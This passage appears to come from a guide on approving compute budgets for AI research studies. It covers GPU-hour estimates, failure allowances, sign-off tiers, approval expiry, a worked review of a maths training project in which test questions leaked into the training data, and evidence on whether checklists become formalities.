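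Each condition for ending a run early needs a number, a date, a person who will act on it, and a baseline for comparison. Hugging Face planned to train its SmolLM3 model on 11 trillion tokens (word fragments). After about one trillion, the model's scores were still rising but were lower than a smaller predecessor's at the same stage. The software had split the model between chips and mistakenly given each part the same random starting values. The pilot runs had used the same split, but their results had seemed reasonable. Hugging Face caught the fault only because it had kept the predecessor's intermediate results, and it restarted the training from the beginning.

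### Estimating the compute

Suppose the 30,000 GPU-hour project in the worked example tests whether a language model gets better at mathematics if an agent first rewrites its training examples as step-by-step explanations. The pilot compared the original and rewritten examples in a 1-billion-parameter model. Its six runs took five hours each on eight GPUs, for a total of 240 GPU-hours. The team spent the other 60 GPU-hours on a timing test, running the full-size 7-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for just under an hour.

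The basic estimate of computing time is the number of runs multiplied by the hours per run and the GPUs per run. The full study needs 12 runs because it compares two sets of examples, each in two mixtures of other text, from three random starting points. Each run trains on 40 billion tokens. In the timing test, 64 GPUs processed about 370,000 tokens a second, so a run should take 30 hours. Twelve runs of 30 hours on 64 GPUs use 23,040 GPU-hours.

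The team then has to allow for failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour, or one for every 50,000 GPU-hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, there is about a 37% chance of at least one failure during the 12 runs. A team that saves its work every hour would lose at most 64 GPU-hours of training per failure.

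Most failed jobs have causes other than GPU errors. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers 1.4 million jobs on GPU machines, about a quarter of which failed. Only 4,322 of those failures, or about 1%, came within twenty seconds of a GPU error. *GPUAlert* reports a higher failure rate on large production clusters, roughly 40%. But a team shouldn't simply add 25% or 40% to its estimate, because these rates count a job that crashes in its first minute the same as one that crashes on its last day.

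Hugging Face's figures for SmolLM3 are more useful here because they are in GPU-hours. The main run took 276,480, and restarting and debugging took another 46,080, or one-sixth as much. Experiments before and during the run used a further 115,200. For the maths project, one-sixth is 3,840 GPU-hours, enough to repeat two of the 12 runs. This allowance is based on only one company's project, so a laboratory should replace it with its own figure as soon as it has records.

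| Part of the estimate | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 12 runs × 30 hours × 64 chips | 23,040 |
| Failures and repeats | one-sixth of the planned runs | 3,840 |
| Testing the trained models | 12 models × 30 GPU-hours | 360 |
| Expected total | | 27,240 |
| Margin for slower running | 10% of the expected total | 2,724 |
| Ceiling | 29,964, rounded up | 30,000 |

The 10% margin comes from the timing test, in which speed varied by up to that much. The study will need about 23,400 GPU-hours if nothing goes wrong, so a fair estimate is 27,000, with a range of 23,000 to 30,000. A team that doubled its estimate to be safe would have permission to run a study twice the size of the one it had described.

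A reviewer can check most of this without knowing the science. *Prepare Requests*, the applicant guide from the American programme ACCESS, lists correctly calculated totals and a justified number of repeats among its criteria for the largest requests. A request can be rejected solely for leaving out performance data, and poor justification is the main reason reviewers cut or refuse requests. In the maths project, the reviewer should ask why the team needs three random starting points. The team can answer by using the pilot's results to show how much scores vary between starting points. With five starting points, the planned runs alone would take 38,400 GPU-hours.

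The team should leave similar room in each job's time limit, because the scheduler kills a job that reaches its limit. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found a high rate of such timeouts on a GPU cluster. A run expected to take 30 hours would fail under a 30-hour limit if it were even slightly slower.

The approval should also set earlier points for a new review, because a team that discovers an overrun only at the ceiling has no hours left to finish the work. A ceiling of 30,000 GPU-hours allows 2,500 for each of the 12 finished runs, including repeats. If the first three runs use more than 7,500 in total, the project is heading past its ceiling, and the team should report this while most of the hours are unused. ACCESS has a similar check for its small and medium awards, releasing up to half of the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report of at most three pages. In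 the maths project, the first 15,000 GPU-hours, half the ceiling, would cover the six runs on one mixture of text. A change to the question, the method or the agent's tools should trigger a new review however few hours the project has used.

### Who signs

The person who requests the computing power knows the project best but also has the most to gain from approval. Many regulations therefore require what DORA calls segregation of duties, which means someone other than the author must approve a change. ACCESS doesn't let committee members review requests from their own institution, their former students or advisers, or their recent collaborators. Google assigned reviews to a separate team of engineers who had reason to put reliability first, and each recruit needed about six months of training.

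A research group can divide the work among three people. The requester assembles the page, a checker from outside the team verifies it, and the person who controls the computing budget signs it. The budget holder is a good choice to sign because they can weigh the project against other uses of the same computing hours. An agent may help write the page, but it should not check or sign it.

How closely these people look should depend on the cost and the hazard. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, advice from Amazon's cloud-computing division on approving changes to AI agents, lists five common mistakes:

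- giving every change the same light check, whether it rewords a prompt or makes the agent more autonomous
- requiring a human signature for every change, which causes queues and encourages people to bypass the process
- setting up a checkpoint without saying what a change must achieve to pass
- finding out during an emergency that nobody can restore the previous version
- treating approval as a single event and not looking again afterwards

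AWS recommends three tiers. Minor edits need only automated tests, and new tool integrations also need a colleague's review. If a change gives the agent more autonomy, a new category of tool or a different model, both a technical lead and a business owner must approve it. The automated tests run first, so nobody spends time reviewing a change that has already failed. A research group could use similar tiers:

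| Full-scale phase | What it needs before it starts |
|---|---|
| Under 10,000 GPU-hours, no new hazard | an automatic check of the progression criteria, and a quota |
| 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, no new hazard | an outside checker and the budget holder |
| Over 100,000 GPU-hours, or any new hazard | both of these, a senior manager, and a safety reviewer who can refuse |

The lower boundary is roughly where a $2,000 review paid for itself in the earlier calculations, and the upper one is only illustrative. A new hazard moves even a small project to the top tier. Higher tiers should also require more paperwork. ACCESS, for example, requires only an abstract for its smallest awards, one page for the next size, and up to ten pages for the main document of the largest.

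If an approver doesn't respond, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and passing the others to a backup approver. A gate on a large study should always pass the decision to a named deputy, because otherwise $75,000 of computing could start without anyone's approval while a manager is on holiday.

The signatory has four options. "Go" releases the hours within the stated limits. "Go with conditions" suits a sound project with a gap that the team can fill while it works, but each condition needs a deadline and someone to check it. ACCESS reviewers sometimes make a shorter award in such cases, so that good research can begin while the applicant answers their questions. "Repeat the pilot" is for when a fault that the team can fix has made the evidence unreliable. "Stop" is for projects that have missed their criteria on reliable evidence, or whose answer is no longer worth the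 resources.

The signatory should record reasons for each decision, partly so that the team can challenge a mistake. ACCESS gives applicants for its largest awards four weeks to appeal. They may correct an error or supply information the reviewers requested, but they can't use the appeal to resubmit a rejected proposal.

### Expiry and amendments

An approval should expire because the evidence behind it goes out of date. Prices change, staff leave, and a newer model may answer the question before the study begins. An old approval can also leave an agent with a working login that nobody monitors. ACCESS typically refuses to extend awards for courses so it can close unused accounts and reduce security risks.

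The approval's expiry date should be based on how long the work will take. On 64 chips, the 12 maths runs would take 15 days if run back to back. A 30-day approval leaves another 15 days for failures and queues.

Projects also change for good reasons, so the team needs a quick way to amend an approval. The Toronto laboratory didn't have one. An amendment should state the old limit, the new one, the reason, the evidence, who approved it and when. The team should add it to the original record without overwriting anything, so that an auditor can see what people knew at each point. DORA recommends making the ordinary approval process fast enough to use in an emergency.

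The original signatory can approve more hours for the same question. A different question, method or hazard needs a new review, because the pilot may provide no evidence about it. Seven successive increases of 10% nearly double a budget, though each looks minor, so the signatory should compare every request with the original ceiling. ACCESS has a stricter rule. Its small and medium projects have a fixed credit limit, and a team that needs more must apply for a larger award. Under the same rule, the maths project would need a new application to go beyond 30,000 GPU-hours.

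### A completed review

The maths team's page might look like this after the outside checker has been through it:

| Item | Evidence | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do step-by-step examples improve a model with 7 billion parameters? Larger models may already lay out solutions well, so a small one can't settle it. | yes |
| Pilot result | Criteria: go at a gain of 3 points or more, amend from 1 to 3, stop below 1. Average accuracy on 1,000 questions rose from 41% to 46%. First attempt. | yes |
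| Outside check | The checker reproduced the scores, but found 80 of the test questions, almost word for word, in the rewritten training examples. | **no** |
| Compute | 27,240 GPU-hours expected; ceiling of 30,000 ($75,000), half released at the start. | yes |
| Hazards of scale | The trained models get no tools or network access. The timing test used the full dataset and the real number of steps. | yes |
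| Monitoring and stop | Two people receive alerts. A colleague stopped a test job in four minutes and restarted it from its saved copy. | yes |
| Agent's freedom | It may restart jobs and fix crashes. It may not change the data, tests, scoring or number of runs. | yes |
| Early end | The budget holder ends the study if the average gain is below 1 point after six runs. | yes |
| Decision | Repeat the pilot. | signed by the budget holder |

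The agent had taken some of its examples from a public collection of problems that also contained 80 of the test questions. The checker scored those 80 separately. On average, the models trained on the new examples answered 72 of them correctly, and the other models answered 32. The leaked questions therefore accounted for 40 of the 50 extra correct answers. On the remaining 920 questions, the average scores were 388 and 378, a gain of 1.1 percentage points.

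That gain falls in the "amend" band, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The budget holder doesn't want to stop a promising project on such weak evidence, and another pilot costs $750 in computing, 1% of the full study's price. The team has to remove the overlapping examples and keep the same thresholds. The checker will choose 4,000 new test questions and keep them where the agent can't read them.

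The larger test matters because a second pilot just like the first couldn't justify a launch. If the clean result counts as a failure, a pass at the same error rates would only cancel it out, returning the idea's chance of success to the original 30%, below the 37.5% required for a launch. If the improved pilot passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, a pass would raise the chance to about 49%, even with the earlier failure included.

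The second pilot shows a gain of 3.4 points, and the checker finds no overlap. The new page covers both attempts. This time the budget holder chooses "go with conditions" and releases 15,000 GPU-hours for the first six runs. A progress report is due before the rest. The approval expires in 30 days.

One of the six runs crashes and has to start again, so together they use 13,620 GPU-hours. The average gain is 2.6 points, well above the level at which the study would end. The agent then proposes testing a third mixture of text, which would take six more runs and bring the project's total to 37,020 GPU-hours. The budget holder releases the second half for the original plan only and asks the team to submit the third mixture as a new request. The remaining runs go smoothly, and the study finishes at 25,320 GPU-hours. The other 4,680 go back to the pool.

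### Whether the checklist becomes paperwork

People can tick every box on a checklist without checking anything, and the best-known evidence of this comes from surgery. In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-point safety checklist that significantly reduced deaths and complications, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

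Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist, thought the most likely explanation was that staff had not actually used the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* cites British observers who found 55% compliance with the checks before surgery and 9% with those after it. In a Dutch study, staff completed the whole list in 39% of operations. These figures come from other countries, so they make Leape's explanation plausible but don't prove it. Scotland's health service cut surgical deaths by 23% over six years with a programme that included checklists, according to Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests*. However, the programme's other measures may have caused the drop.

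Approval boards can become a formality as well. *Implementing technology change*, a study by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, covered over a million changes to firms' computer systems in 2019. The firms' boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Still, 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are also more complex, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the boards were useless. Firms with fewer incidents tended to make smaller, more frequent changes and to draw on a wide range of expertise when assessing risks.

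After Google's launch checklist had grown long and complex, the company for a time required a vice-president's approval to add a question. Its later rule was that each question needed a justification, ideally a past launch disaster. Reviewers also used a very short list for simple launches, which made up 30% of reviews by 2008. Even so, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small service was legendary within the company. A laboratory should expect its own list to grow too, and should regularly remove questions. AWS's *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* recommends drawing questions from an organisation's own past incidents, which gives reviewers a way to decide which ones to keep.

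Review items that require an action, such as stopping a job or recalculating a score, are harder to fake than items that only need a tick. A laboratory can test whether its review works by recording which items have changed a decision, and by occasionally giving checkers a pilot with a deliberate fault, such as test questions hidden in the training data. If checkers usually miss the fault, the laboratory should automate the search for that kind of fault or give them more time.
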